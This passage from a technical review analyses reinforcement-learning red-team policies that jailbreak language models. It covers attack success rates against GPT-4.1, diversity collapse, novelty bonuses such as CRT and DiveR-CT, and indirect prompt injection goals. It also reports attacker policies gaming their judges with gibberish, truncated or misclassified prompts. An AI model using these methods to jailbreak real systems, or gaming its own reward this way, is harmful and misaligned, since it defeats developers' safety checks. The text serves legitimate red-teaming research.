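where $a$ is how well the answer fits the request, $c$ is how harmful it is and $d$ is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. An off-topic answer or a refusal scores close to 0. An answer that is on topic and detailed but completely harmless can still score 0.5, so this isn't quite a severity score.

Another reward, with half the weight, scores the prompt itself for sticking to the request, following the strategy in the policy's instructions and being coherent. The policy is therefore rewarded for more than success, but no part of the reward depends on whether it has written a similar prompt before. Rewarding it for following one prescribed strategy might even add to the narrowing.

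With a single prompt per request, training raised the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% on held-out AdvBench requests, for a policy based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B. In conversations of up to five turns, the rate rose from 59.1% to 90.0%. Removing the base model's safety training did not make it a better attacker, since that version succeeded 22.5% of the time with a single prompt. The policy must therefore have learned something about getting past the target's defences, beyond no longer refusing to write attacks.

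Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the red-team policy narrowed to a small set of framings. They tried two remedies that act on entropy at the level of single tokens (words or word pieces). One adds an entropy bonus to the first five tokens of each prompt, which tend to determine the prompt's approach. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each token's contribution to the update so that total entropy stays roughly constant. They trained three policies for 200 steps each and drew eight prompts per request.

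| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the prompts slightly more varied but lowered the success rate by ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made them incoherent. OPEFO changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the prompts and found that the bonus had mostly produced superficial variations on the same few approaches.

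Suppose a policy picks at random among eight wordings of one approach. Its entropy is $\ln 8\approx 2.08$. A policy that picks at random among eight approaches, with one wording each, has the same entropy. An entropy bonus rewards both policies equally, and rewording is usually the easier way to earn the bonus. Diversity terms that compare whole prompts can have the same weakness. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains policies to plant malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads, finds that policies can satisfy such terms by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks levels off.

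Narrowing also matters for defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternately trained the policy and its target. The attack success rate against this target fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of jailbreak prompts that had circulated online. They suggest that the target had been trained against too few kinds of attack. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a target against a more varied policy.

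### Attack diversity retention

The comparison of remedies involves only trained policies, so it doesn't give the amount of variety that training removed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measures this with attack diversity retention (ADR), the trained policy's spread within each behaviour divided by the untrained policy's. A behaviour here is one harmful request from the list. For each behaviour $b$, the policy writes eight prompts after $u$ training updates, and an embedding model turns each into a vector. Let $d_b(u)$ be the mean cosine distance between all pairs of valid prompts for that behaviour. Then

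$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the policy has kept all its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. In one of Tava's runs, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, giving an ADR of 0.60. Because ADR compares only prompts written for the same request, a policy can't score well by moving between topics.

Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with a reward of 1 if a classifier judged the attack successful and 0 otherwise. Each round updated the policy twice and the target once. At each policy update, the policy wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 behaviours, and Tava measured ADR on 26 other behaviours. Before training, Tava decided to count the policy as narrowed if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 while the policy remained effective.

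| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Success of the first prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

The success rates are measured against the original target, so they don't depend on how much the target had learned. All three runs met the criterion at round 12, but none did at rounds 4 or 8. In two of the runs, variety rose sharply at first, with ADR reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates, so checking only at the start would have suggested that training made the policy more varied.

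Part of the fall in ADR comes from the policies' prompts growing to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, since longer prompts sit closer together in embedding space even before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that all stay below 1 but reach above 0.75. The loss is probably about 30% rather than nearly 40%, and even 30% may be a little high because Tava decided when to stop after seeing the runs cross the threshold.

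Few of the prompts were copies. The share of near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95) rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%, so a redundancy penalty that caught only near-duplicates would miss most of the convergence.

It is less clear how ADR relates to variety of strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of prompts that shared a request, a strategy or both, and found that similarity depends more on the request than on the strategy. With one embedding model, the mean distance between two prompts for the same request was 0.35 if they used different strategies and 0.28 if they used the same one. On these figures, if a policy went from using a different strategy every time to using only one, the spread of its prompts would fall by just 19%, and by at most 29% with the paper's other combinations of embedding model and strategy list. ADR could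 therefore still be 0.7 or 0.8, close to Tava's threshold or above it, when the policy uses only one strategy. Tava used a different embedding model, so this is only a rough guide, but an ADR of 0.63 probably reflects greater similarity among prompts that use the same strategy as well as a narrower choice of strategies.

Tava's own runs support this. An automatic labeller sorted the successful prompts into seven families. At the end of run 1, a single family accounted for 79% of the successes, while in run 3 no family accounted for more than 32%. Both runs finished with an ADR of 0.63, so ADR doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who cares how many different weaknesses are found.

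### Six possible causes

A follow-up by Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, considers six explanations for the narrowing:

- The target learns to refuse most attacks, so only a few kinds still work.
- Some kinds of prompt succeed more often than others from the start.
- The reward makes successful prompts more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.
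- Each update uses at most 512 prompts, and the sample might be unrepresentative.
- A few very large updates push the policy into a small region.
- ADR falls for some other reason, such as length.

Tava trained three policies for 24 updates each from the same random seed. One faced a target that trained alongside it, as before, and another faced a frozen target. The third also faced a co-trained target but learned at half the rate.

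| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful prompts after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful prompts after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The policy also narrowed against a frozen target, so narrowing doesn't require the target to adapt. If anything, co-training delayed narrowing, probably because a target that learns to refuse the policy's most frequent attack removes the reward for repeating it. Some researchers produce this effect on purpose by patching the target. The delay didn't last, and by update 24 the two policies had almost the same ADR.

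The size of the delay is uncertain. The co-trained run's ADR of 0.891 after 12 updates looks unusually high, since the three earlier runs with co-trained targets had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point. The frozen-target policy was 0.40 behind that run, but only 0.27 behind the average of all four co-trained runs. Chance differences between runs are also large early on. The co-trained and frozen settings are identical for the first two updates, yet their ADRs differed by 0.16 at that point.

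With the learning rate halved, the policy had kept all its variety after 12 updates, but it had also learned very little. Among checkpoints at which 50% to 60% of prompts succeeded, mean ADR was 0.71 at the half rate, 0.87 with the co-trained target and 0.64 with the frozen one. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, so the order isn't reliable, but the results show no sign that slower training gives more variety for the same success rate.

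Tava can dismiss the sampling explanation fairly confidently, since the prompts selected for training were as varied as the full set. The half-rate policy had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread, so large updates are not necessary for narrowing. Comparing prompts of similar length raises ADR by 0.05 to 0.14, but ADR still falls substantially in at least two of the three runs.

That leaves the explanations based on success and reward. Tava looked at each new prompt's nearest neighbour among the previous batch's prompts for the same behaviour. New prompts succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when that neighbour had succeeded than when it had failed. This held for all three policies, and the advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated. Successful prompts were also more alike than prompts in general at every one of the 72 updates in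 the three earlier runs, including the first. A policy that moves towards its successes is therefore moving towards a narrower set. The movement can be small, since a loss of 2% per update compounds to an ADR of 0.62 over 24 updates.

The evidence for this account is all correlational and comes from one seed per arm, one judge and one embedding model. No arm included a novelty reward, so the experiment can't show that changing the reward would prevent narrowing. Tava also didn't measure whether an update makes a given successful prompt more likely, which is the central step in the argument. In the earlier runs, families over-represented among the successes barely tended to grow at the next update, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01, which fits the account poorly. The families are crude, and one guess is that the policy is converging on something finer, such as a particular opening.

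The single judge is a more serious problem because no person checked its decisions. If it tended to misclassify one style of prompt and response as a success, the policy would narrow onto that style, and the records would look the same.

### How GRPO treats repetition

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how a modest edge can take over. If a group of prompts written for the same request earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, prompt $i$ receives the advantage

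$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Training raises the probability of prompts with positive advantages and lowers that of prompts with negative ones. (In practice there is a tiny constant in the denominator, and a group with identical rewards gets advantages of 0.)

In an illustrative example not taken from these papers, three prompts in a group of four succeed and one fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the failure gets −1.73. If two of the successes are near-duplicates, the advantages stay the same because the reward doesn't depend on similarity, so training reinforces the repeated idea twice and the distinct one once.

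Subtracting 0.5 from each near-duplicate changes the rewards to 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. The mean is now 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the advantages become 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. Training therefore reinforces only the distinct success and neither encourages nor discourages the near-duplicates, even though both succeeded.

Without such a penalty, GRPO can discourage prompts that work quite well. Late in training, about 85% of the co-trained policy's prompts in Tava's experiment began with the same four words. These prompts succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest succeeded 52% of the time. Treating all the prompts as one large group gives a mean reward of 0.605 and a standard deviation of 0.489. The average advantage is then $(0.62-0.605)/0.489\approx+0.03$ for the common opening and $(0.52-0.605)/0.489\approx-0.17$ for everything else. These rough estimates are close to the averages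 Tava recorded over a slightly earlier stretch of training, which were near 0 and between −0.12 and −0.18, respectively. On average, training discouraged alternatives that succeeded about half the time because they did slightly worse than the common opening, which is the wrong comparison for a search meant to find different failures.

GRPO also gives heavy weight to rare successes. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of +3.87, while each of 15 successes has +0.26. Early in training, when most prompts fail, a few lucky finds can decide which approach the policy pursues. In Tava's earlier runs, lone successes supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three. The policies kept narrowing in between, so early luck might explain which pattern they settle on but not why the narrowing continues.

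The effect of a redundancy penalty depends on the rest of the group, so adding one does not fully solve the problem. If the penalty in the four-prompt example were 1 instead of 0.5, the near-duplicates would get the same advantage as the failure, −0.58, and the policy would learn to avoid a method that works. If all four prompts succeeded and two were near-duplicates, even a penalty of 0.01 would give the near-duplicates an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would be just 0.005. As success rates rise and more groups contain only successes, a penalty meant as a small correction can provide most of the training signal.

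Song and colleagues guard against this by normalising their diversity reward separately and setting a minimum for its standard deviation. A minimum of 0.1, which they use for their strategy score, would shrink the advantages in the last example to ±0.05. Such details seem to matter in practice. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term improved variety but slightly reduced success in one configuration, and made training collapse in another. The researchers could not identify why it collapsed.

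## Curiosity-driven red-teaming: a bonus for unfamiliar prompts

If a red-team policy writes a narrow range of prompts because its reward depends only on success, an obvious remedy is to add a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already written. Hong and colleagues did this in a method they call curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT). The name comes from older reinforcement learning work in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Later methods have changed how CRT measures novelty and how it balances novelty against harm, and some now outperform it by a wide margin.

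### How CRT scores a prompt

CRT's reward combines the judge's toxicity score, between 0 and 1, with a KL penalty (weight 0.001), an entropy bonus (weight 0.01) and two novelty rewards. Only the novelty rewards depend on what the policy has written before, and each has a weight of 1, the same as the judge score.

One novelty reward is negative SelfBLEU, which penalises a prompt for sharing short word sequences with the policy's earlier prompts. Suppose the history contains "what is the capital of France". The new prompt "what is the capital of Spain" shares four of its five two-word sequences with it, so its novelty reward is low. "Name France's capital city" shares none and counts as new, although it means the same as the earlier prompt about France.

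The other novelty reward compares meaning, to catch repeats of that sort. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of prompt $x$, scaled to length 1, the reward is

$$B_{\cos}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x'),$$

where $\mathcal X$ is everything the policy has generated so far in training. Each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

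Here is an invented example with three prompts in the history, of which the first two are rather alike.

| New prompt | Similarity to the three earlier prompts | Bonus as a sum | Bonus as an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the first | 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Distinct prompt | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The bonus is a penalty that is smaller for the distinct prompt. Whether this outweighs the repeat's higher toxicity score depends on whether the policy's reward uses the sum or the average of the penalty terms. If the judge gives the repeat 0.95 and the distinct prompt 0.30, the total rewards with the sum are −1.15 and −0.30, so the distinct prompt gets the higher reward. With the average, they are 0.25 and 0.10, so the repeat does.

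The published formula uses a sum, but the code probably averaged. Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked best and suggest this is because the novelty rewards have the same range as the judge score, which would be true only of an average. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CRT first released in 2024, also treats the formula as an average.

### Experiments on small models

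Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 (137 million parameters) as the red-team policy throughout. They trained it with PPO and ran each method with three random seeds.

| | Text continuation | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews | GPT2-alpaca; Dolly-v2-7B |
| What the policy sees | First four words of a film review | A numbered list of three random instructions |
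| What it writes | The next few words | The fourth instruction |
| Prompts generated | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Penalty for gibberish | No | Yes |

These models are now obsolete, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments still help show what each term in the reward does.

Hong and colleagues compared their method with plain reinforcement learning (the judge score and KL penalty alone), a version with a bonus for varied responses, and zero-shot and few-shot prompting of an untrained generator. They counted every prompt that a method generated during training, not just those from the finished policy. That seems right, because the useful output of a search is the collection of failures it finds. They reported the share of prompts that drew a response above a given toxicity threshold, and measured the variety of those successful prompts by SelfBLEU and embedding distance.

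On text continuation, CRT drew about as many toxic responses as the other reinforcement learning methods, with much more varied prompts. On instruction following, it drew more toxic responses and its prompts were more varied, against both targets. Hong and colleagues suspect that toxic responses are harder to find in this setting, so exploration helps the policy find them. Plain reinforcement learning's prompts also looked varied against GPT2-alpaca, but few of them drew strongly toxic responses.

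This comparison measures variety with the same two quantities that CRT is rewarded for, so CRT would be expected to score well. The ablations, which Hong and colleagues ran on text continuation, give somewhat better evidence. Adding only the SelfBLEU reward also raised embedding diversity, so the gains were not limited to the measure used in training. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity and the number of toxic responses but left SelfBLEU diversity unchanged. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped, but the prompts stayed far less varied than CRT's. All three bonuses together gave the most variety. Randomness alone therefore seems to be a poor substitute for comparing new prompts with past ones.

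Strings of random words share few sequences with other text, so a novelty reward encourages a policy to write nonsense. For instruction following, Hong and colleagues countered this with a gibberish penalty, which subtracted from the reward a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt was gibberish. They report that every method learned to write mostly readable text. However, CRT sometimes wrote prompts that broke off halfway, exploiting Dolly's tendency to continue an unfinished sentence instead of treating it as an instruction.

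### The test on a safety-tuned model

Meta had fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to avoid toxic output, and the model had produced no toxic responses on a standard set of test prompts. CRT found 196 prompts that drew responses classified as toxic by its classifier. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to elicit toxic responses. Their 100 prompts produced no response with a toxicity probability above 0.5.

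The comparison can't support Hong and colleagues' view that this result is a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming. If the run generated 40,000 prompts, as the other instruction-following runs did, then 196 successes is a rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 prompts would produce no successes about 61% of the time, so the people might have been just as good per prompt as the policy, or better. The policy's clear advantage is the number of prompts it can generate. Hong and colleagues also give no count for plain reinforcement learning on this target, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 196 successes came from the novelty rewards.

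It's also doubtful that many of the 196 are failures. The main text prints four of them, and none would strike most readers as toxic. The highest-scoring response, at 94%, politely tells the user that a medical career isn't feasible because the user is a language model. Another, at 85%, claims that a child cannot do anything for a parent. These answers are wrong and a little insulting, but the search seems to have found confused replies that the judge wrongly scores as toxic.

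### Why varied responses did not give varied prompts

The baseline with a bonus for varied responses, which Hong and colleagues attribute to Casper and colleagues (2023), rewards the policy when the target's responses are far apart in embedding space. It produced less varied prompts than CRT on both tasks.

Suppose a policy sends the target the same question four times. The target samples its words at random, so the four replies differ, with an average similarity of 0.3. Another policy sends four different questions and gets nearly the same insult each time, with an average similarity of 0.9. A bonus equal to one minus the average similarity gives the first policy 0.7 and the second 0.1, even though only the second ran four different tests. This is roughly what happened with Dolly, where most of the sample prompts from this baseline repeat a single question and the replies vary. The bonus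 also doesn't depend on past attempts, so a question that draws varied replies keeps earning it however often the policy has sent it.

However, this result may not count against the original method. The benchmark paper *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original definition as a distance within each batch between the target model's "embeddings of the generated prompts". That seems to describe how the target represents the prompts rather than its responses. If so, Hong and colleagues tested a different reward, and their baseline differs from CRT in using responses instead of prompts and possibly one batch instead of the whole history. Comparing CRT with a bonus for varied prompts within each batch would show how much the history adds.

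Variety in responses is a reasonable goal, since a developer cares about what the target does wrong. But embedding distance between replies reflects chance differences in wording as well as differences in the kind of harm.

### Where the bonus goes wrong

Like any reward that simply adds novelty, CRT's can favour odd but harmless prompts if the weights are wrong. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the right weights may depend on the model and task, although they used the same ones in every experiment. Zhao and colleagues' results show that CRT is sensitive to both the weights and the novelty measure. Against GPT2-alpaca, 69% of prompts succeeded when the judge score had a weight of 0.4, but only 44% did at 0.3. When they kept the weight at 0.4 and changed only how CRT measured semantic novelty, 48% succeeded. With the original weight of 1, CRT's success rate fell sharply against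 Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where toxic responses are harder to get but unusual prompts are just as easy to write.

A policy can also earn the bonus for new wording while testing the same weakness. Many of the CRT prompts that Zhao and colleagues print are questions about whether some group of people has some bad trait, with a different group or trait each time. The target fails in much the same way each time, by agreeing with a loaded question. Changing the nouns shifts the embedding and breaks up the word sequences, so the prompts score as partly new on both novelty rewards. These variations can help show which groups the target will insult, but a count of distinct prompts would greatly overstate the number of distinct weaknesses.

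A third problem is that, if the cosine reward is a sum, its scale grows with the history. With 30,000 earlier prompts in the same proportions as in the example above, the gap between the repeat and the distinct prompt would be 15,000, while the judge score can contribute at most 1. Toxicity would then have almost no effect on what the policy learns.

An average avoids this but has the opposite fault, which Zhao and colleagues analyze. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so adding one prompt to a history of $t$ prompts can change the average by at most about $2/(t+1)$, or 0.002 after 1,000 prompts. If the policy has written 90,000 prompts and then finds an odd one whose average similarity to them is 0, it can write that prompt 10,000 times before the average reaches $10{,}000/100{,}000=0.1$. A new prompt with an average similarity of 0.3 would get a smaller bonus than the ten-thousandth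 copy. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average embedding of CRT's prompts over training and found that it moved mainly in one direction, which is consistent with a policy that keeps returning to outliers.

SelfBLEU is less affected by this, because a word sequence counts as repeated if it occurs in any earlier prompt, no matter how many other prompts there are. But a long history will contain most common two-word sequences, so an original question in plain English may look repetitive. SelfBLEU is also slow to compute, so Zheng and colleagues compare each prompt with a random sample of at most three batches' worth of earlier ones.

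### Harm as a constraint

Zhao and colleagues make two changes to CRT. The first is to stop maximising toxicity. They argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a response scored 0.96 to one scored 0.83, especially as the score is often only the classifier's confidence. DiveR-CT therefore maximises novelty on the condition that toxicity reaches a threshold $\tau$. In practice, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb E\big[N(x)+\lambda\,(R(y)-\tau)\big],$$

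where $N(x)$ contains the novelty rewards, entropy bonus and KL penalty. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average toxicity is below the threshold and falls once it is above. If $\tau$ is 0.7, a batch averages 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, one update with their learning rate raises $\lambda$ to about 1.04 (leaving out momentum). A second constraint of the same form limits gibberish.

The main change from CRT is that the weight on toxicity now adjusts automatically, which addresses the problem of choosing it by hand for every target. The method otherwise stays close to CRT, because at any given moment the policy is still maximising a weighted sum. A response scored 0.96 still earns $0.13\lambda$ more than one scored 0.83. The condition also applies to the average, so a policy can meet a threshold of 0.7 with seven responses scored 1 and three scored 0.

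The second change is to compare each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the policy has written an odd prompt 16 times, those neighbours are all copies, and the semantic bonus drops to its minimum of −1. Under CRT's average, 10,000 copies barely changed the bonus.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT2-alpaca as both the policy and the target, with three seeds and 512,000 prompts per run. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted CRT's weight until its success rate was close to DiveR-CT's. The last three columns cover only successful prompts, and higher values mean the prompts are more varied.

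| Method | ASR | 1 − SelfBLEU | Mean embedding distance | Semantic Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| CRT, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| CRT, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| CRT, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
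| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| Untrained generator | 0.1% | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

By far the largest gain in the table is in mean embedding distance, which rises more than tenfold from plain reinforcement learning to CRT while the success rate hardly changes. DiveR-CT's further gains in mean distance are small, and with three seeds they could easily be chance. Its lead on the Vendi score looks more reliable. This score estimates the effective number of different prompts in a sample, so it accounts for clustering, which mean distance does not. For example, two tight clusters that lie far apart have a large mean distance but contain only two sorts of prompt.

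Both changes seem to contribute to that lead, though it's hard to say how much each contributes. When DiveR-CT compared prompts with the whole history instead of 16 neighbours, its Vendi score fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, still well above CRT's 0.084 at the same success rate. That suggests most of the lead comes from the constraint. But giving CRT the 16 neighbours raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102, compared with 0.128 for DiveR-CT at roughly similar success rates. By that comparison, the use of neighbours would account for about two-fifths of the lead.

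The untrained generator is the closest baseline here to random testing, and it almost never succeeded. It is a weak baseline, since an untrained GPT-2 has little ability to provoke another model. Its measures of variety are also hard to interpret, because its successful prompts apparently share few word sequences yet have nearly identical embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They fine-tuned GPT2-alpaca to refuse the successful prompts from each method, then attacked each resulting model with three separate sets of red-teaming prompts. The model trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted these attacks best, followed by the one trained on CRT's. This is better evidence than the diversity scores because the test doesn't use any quantity that the policies were rewarded for increasing.

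Easing the pressure on toxicity in DiveR-CT was also meant to stop the policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes. When a second classifier rescored the prompts, DiveR-CT kept more of its success rate than CRT did, and plain reinforcement learning lost a great deal. The main text and the appendix name different models as the second classifier, so this result needs some caution. In tests against the two Llama chat models, the judge misjudged some responses under every kind of reward. Llama-3 declined several requests from the plain policy, and the judge gave the refusals toxicity scores of 64% to 83%. A harmless answer to a CRT question about fertility in pigs scored 98%. DiveR-CT's misjudged examples include sarcastic replies to prompts that asked for sarcasm. A novelty bonus doesn't correct the judge's errors, and it may lead the policy to find more prompts that trigger them.

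### How these bonuses have fared since

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented five methods, including CRT and DiveR-CT, on the same PPO code and gave each 50,000 queries and three seeds. They recalculated every prompt's novelty against the full history at the end of training, because scores from early in a run aren't comparable with later ones. They also excluded gibberish. DiveR-CT did better than CRT, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that constraints help.

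However, their version of DiveR-CT constrains only gibberish and still maximises toxicity, so it doesn't test Zhao and colleagues' main idea. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, constraining gibberish instead of penalising it barely changed the Vendi score (0.123 against 0.120), so the nearest neighbours may explain more of the advantage in the benchmark.

The benchmark also covers CALM, which gives the policy a novelty bonus after every token instead of once per prompt. CALM found toxic responses sooner than DiveR-CT, but with less variety. Zheng and colleagues then tried a bonus based on the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour, which beat CRT and DiveR-CT by a large margin on text continuation but only matched them on instruction following. The benchmark's combined score multiplies toxicity by this same quantity, so the large margin partly follows from how the score is defined.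 With GPT-2 still as the policy, no existing method scored above 0.5, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that there is much room for improvement. But the score has no obvious maximum, so it's unclear how far from good 0.5 is.

CRT looks much worse in a newer comparison in *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which uses the somewhat more modern Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as both policy and target. ToxiPrompt trains the policy in two stages, first to write varied prompts regardless of toxicity, and then to draw toxic responses, with only a small weight on novelty. Both stages measure novelty within a batch of eight prompts, so no growing history distorts the scale, but nothing stops the policy from returning to old prompts in a later batch.

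| Method | SelfBLEU (lower is more varied) | Share of distinct two-word sequences | Toxicity | Harmonic mean of variety and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.466 | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

CRT came last of five methods on every measure. It also came last when three people rated a sample of each method's most harmful responses, with a mean of 0.333 against ToxiPrompt's 0.850. The toxicity of the responses it drew fell further, to 0.140 and 0.121, on Qwen and Mistral targets. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw with the Llama chat models. Fixed weights are a likely reason, so a retuned CRT might do better. ToxiPrompt also has an advantage at test time because it writes several candidates and keeps the one that drew the most toxic response, which would help any of these methods.

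I would not take ToxiPrompt's near-perfect variety at face value either.

ToxiPrompt's five highest-scoring prompts are mostly word salad, alternating obscene words from several languages with fragments of computer code. The same few words recur from prompt to prompt in a different order. SelfBLEU and the count of distinct two-word sequences both depend on word order, so shuffling the words makes these prompts look almost completely different. The toxicity scores are also questionable, since Perspective, the classifier that Lee and Lee used, gave 0.761 to one of the five responses even though it recommends treating the issues "sensitively". A gibberish penalty like the one in CRT would probably rule out most of these prompts, which might considerably reduce ToxiPrompt's lead in variety.

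## Diverse goals first, attacks second: a reward for each goal

A policy trained with a novelty bonus has to find new kinds of failure by itself, and it often gets the bonus by rewording tests for a kind it has already found. A red team can instead choose the failures to look for in advance and train the policy to pursue whichever one its instructions name. The tests then differ because the goals differ, even if the policy uses the same approach for every goal. This makes results harder to interpret, because variety in the finished tests may come from the list of goals, from what the policy learned, or from both.

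### A list of goals and a rule for each

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split red-teaming into two stages. In the first, a language model writes a long list of goals. It either produces 200 at a time from a few examples or converts a collection of requests that people wrote while red-teaming a chatbot. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, with a criterion for checking the response, such as whether it urges daily exercise. The goals need to be varied at this stage, but they don't have to work as attacks.

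In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains one policy on the whole list of goals. The policy receives each goal's instruction and a plain example of an attack, which usually wouldn't work. A judge then answers a yes-or-no question based on the goal's criterion. Because the question changes with the goal, the policy can't earn the success reward by getting the same response every time.

A rule for each goal also allows training on failures that no general classifier can recognise. One of the two tasks that Beutel and colleagues studied is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Advice to exercise daily is a fine answer for one user but a sign of a successful injection for another, so the judge has to be given the goal.

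The full reward is a product of four terms:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{style}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ is high when the prompt's embedding is close to that of the example attack. A cosine similarity of 0.90 gives a reward of 0.82, and one of 0.60 gives only 0.18. Rewarding similarity encourages variety because every goal has its own example, so a policy that stays near the examples can't write the same prompt for every goal. This term applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and $R_{\text{style}}$ applies only to later ones.

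Beutel and colleagues include $R_{\text{length}}$ because the policy learned to make prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text. Prompts up to a length of 100 lose almost none of their reward, and those of 200 or more lose about half. The reward multiplies four terms, none of which measures severity, so that the policy keeps optimizing all of them. The length term stays above 0.5 because a factor close to zero harms training.

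### Earlier attempts, with the topic removed

Even with varied goals, the policy tended to use the same format. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, the policy receives feedback on whether it succeeded and whether the prompt was too similar to earlier ones, along with a request for a different prompt. $R_{\text{style}}$ falls as the new prompt gets closer to the most similar earlier attempt.

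The policy needs its earlier attempts as input because the reward depends on them. Böttinger and colleagues' fuzzer had no such record. With one, the policy can learn, as a general rule, to avoid whatever it has just tried. But the record covers only one goal at a time, so a policy could repeat the same five styles for every goal without losing any of this reward.

Five attempts at one goal share a topic, so the easiest way to increase the ordinary embedding distance between them is to change the subject, which means abandoning the goal. Beutel and colleagues remove this incentive by finding the subspace spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and subtracting from each prompt's embedding the part that lies in it. The remainder should mostly reflect style.

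In a toy version, an embedding has three components, with the first representing topic and the other two style. Suppose the first attempt's embedding is $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$.

| Second attempt | Embedding | 1 − similarity, whole embedding | 1 − similarity, style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, new style | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 |
| New topic, same style | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.28 | 0 |

When the reward is computed from the whole embedding, it is more than three times as large for leaving the topic as for changing the style. Removing the topic component from the embedding eliminates the reward for leaving the topic.

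Real embeddings don't separate so neatly, and the subtraction also removes the example attacks' own style. Beutel and colleagues also rescale the diversity scores within each batch, because an attempt is usually closer to the nearest of four earlier attempts than to a single earlier one. An average attempt then earns about 0.5 however repetitive the batch is, so the term rewards an attempt for being less repetitive than others in the batch.

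### Results on prompt injection and unsafe content

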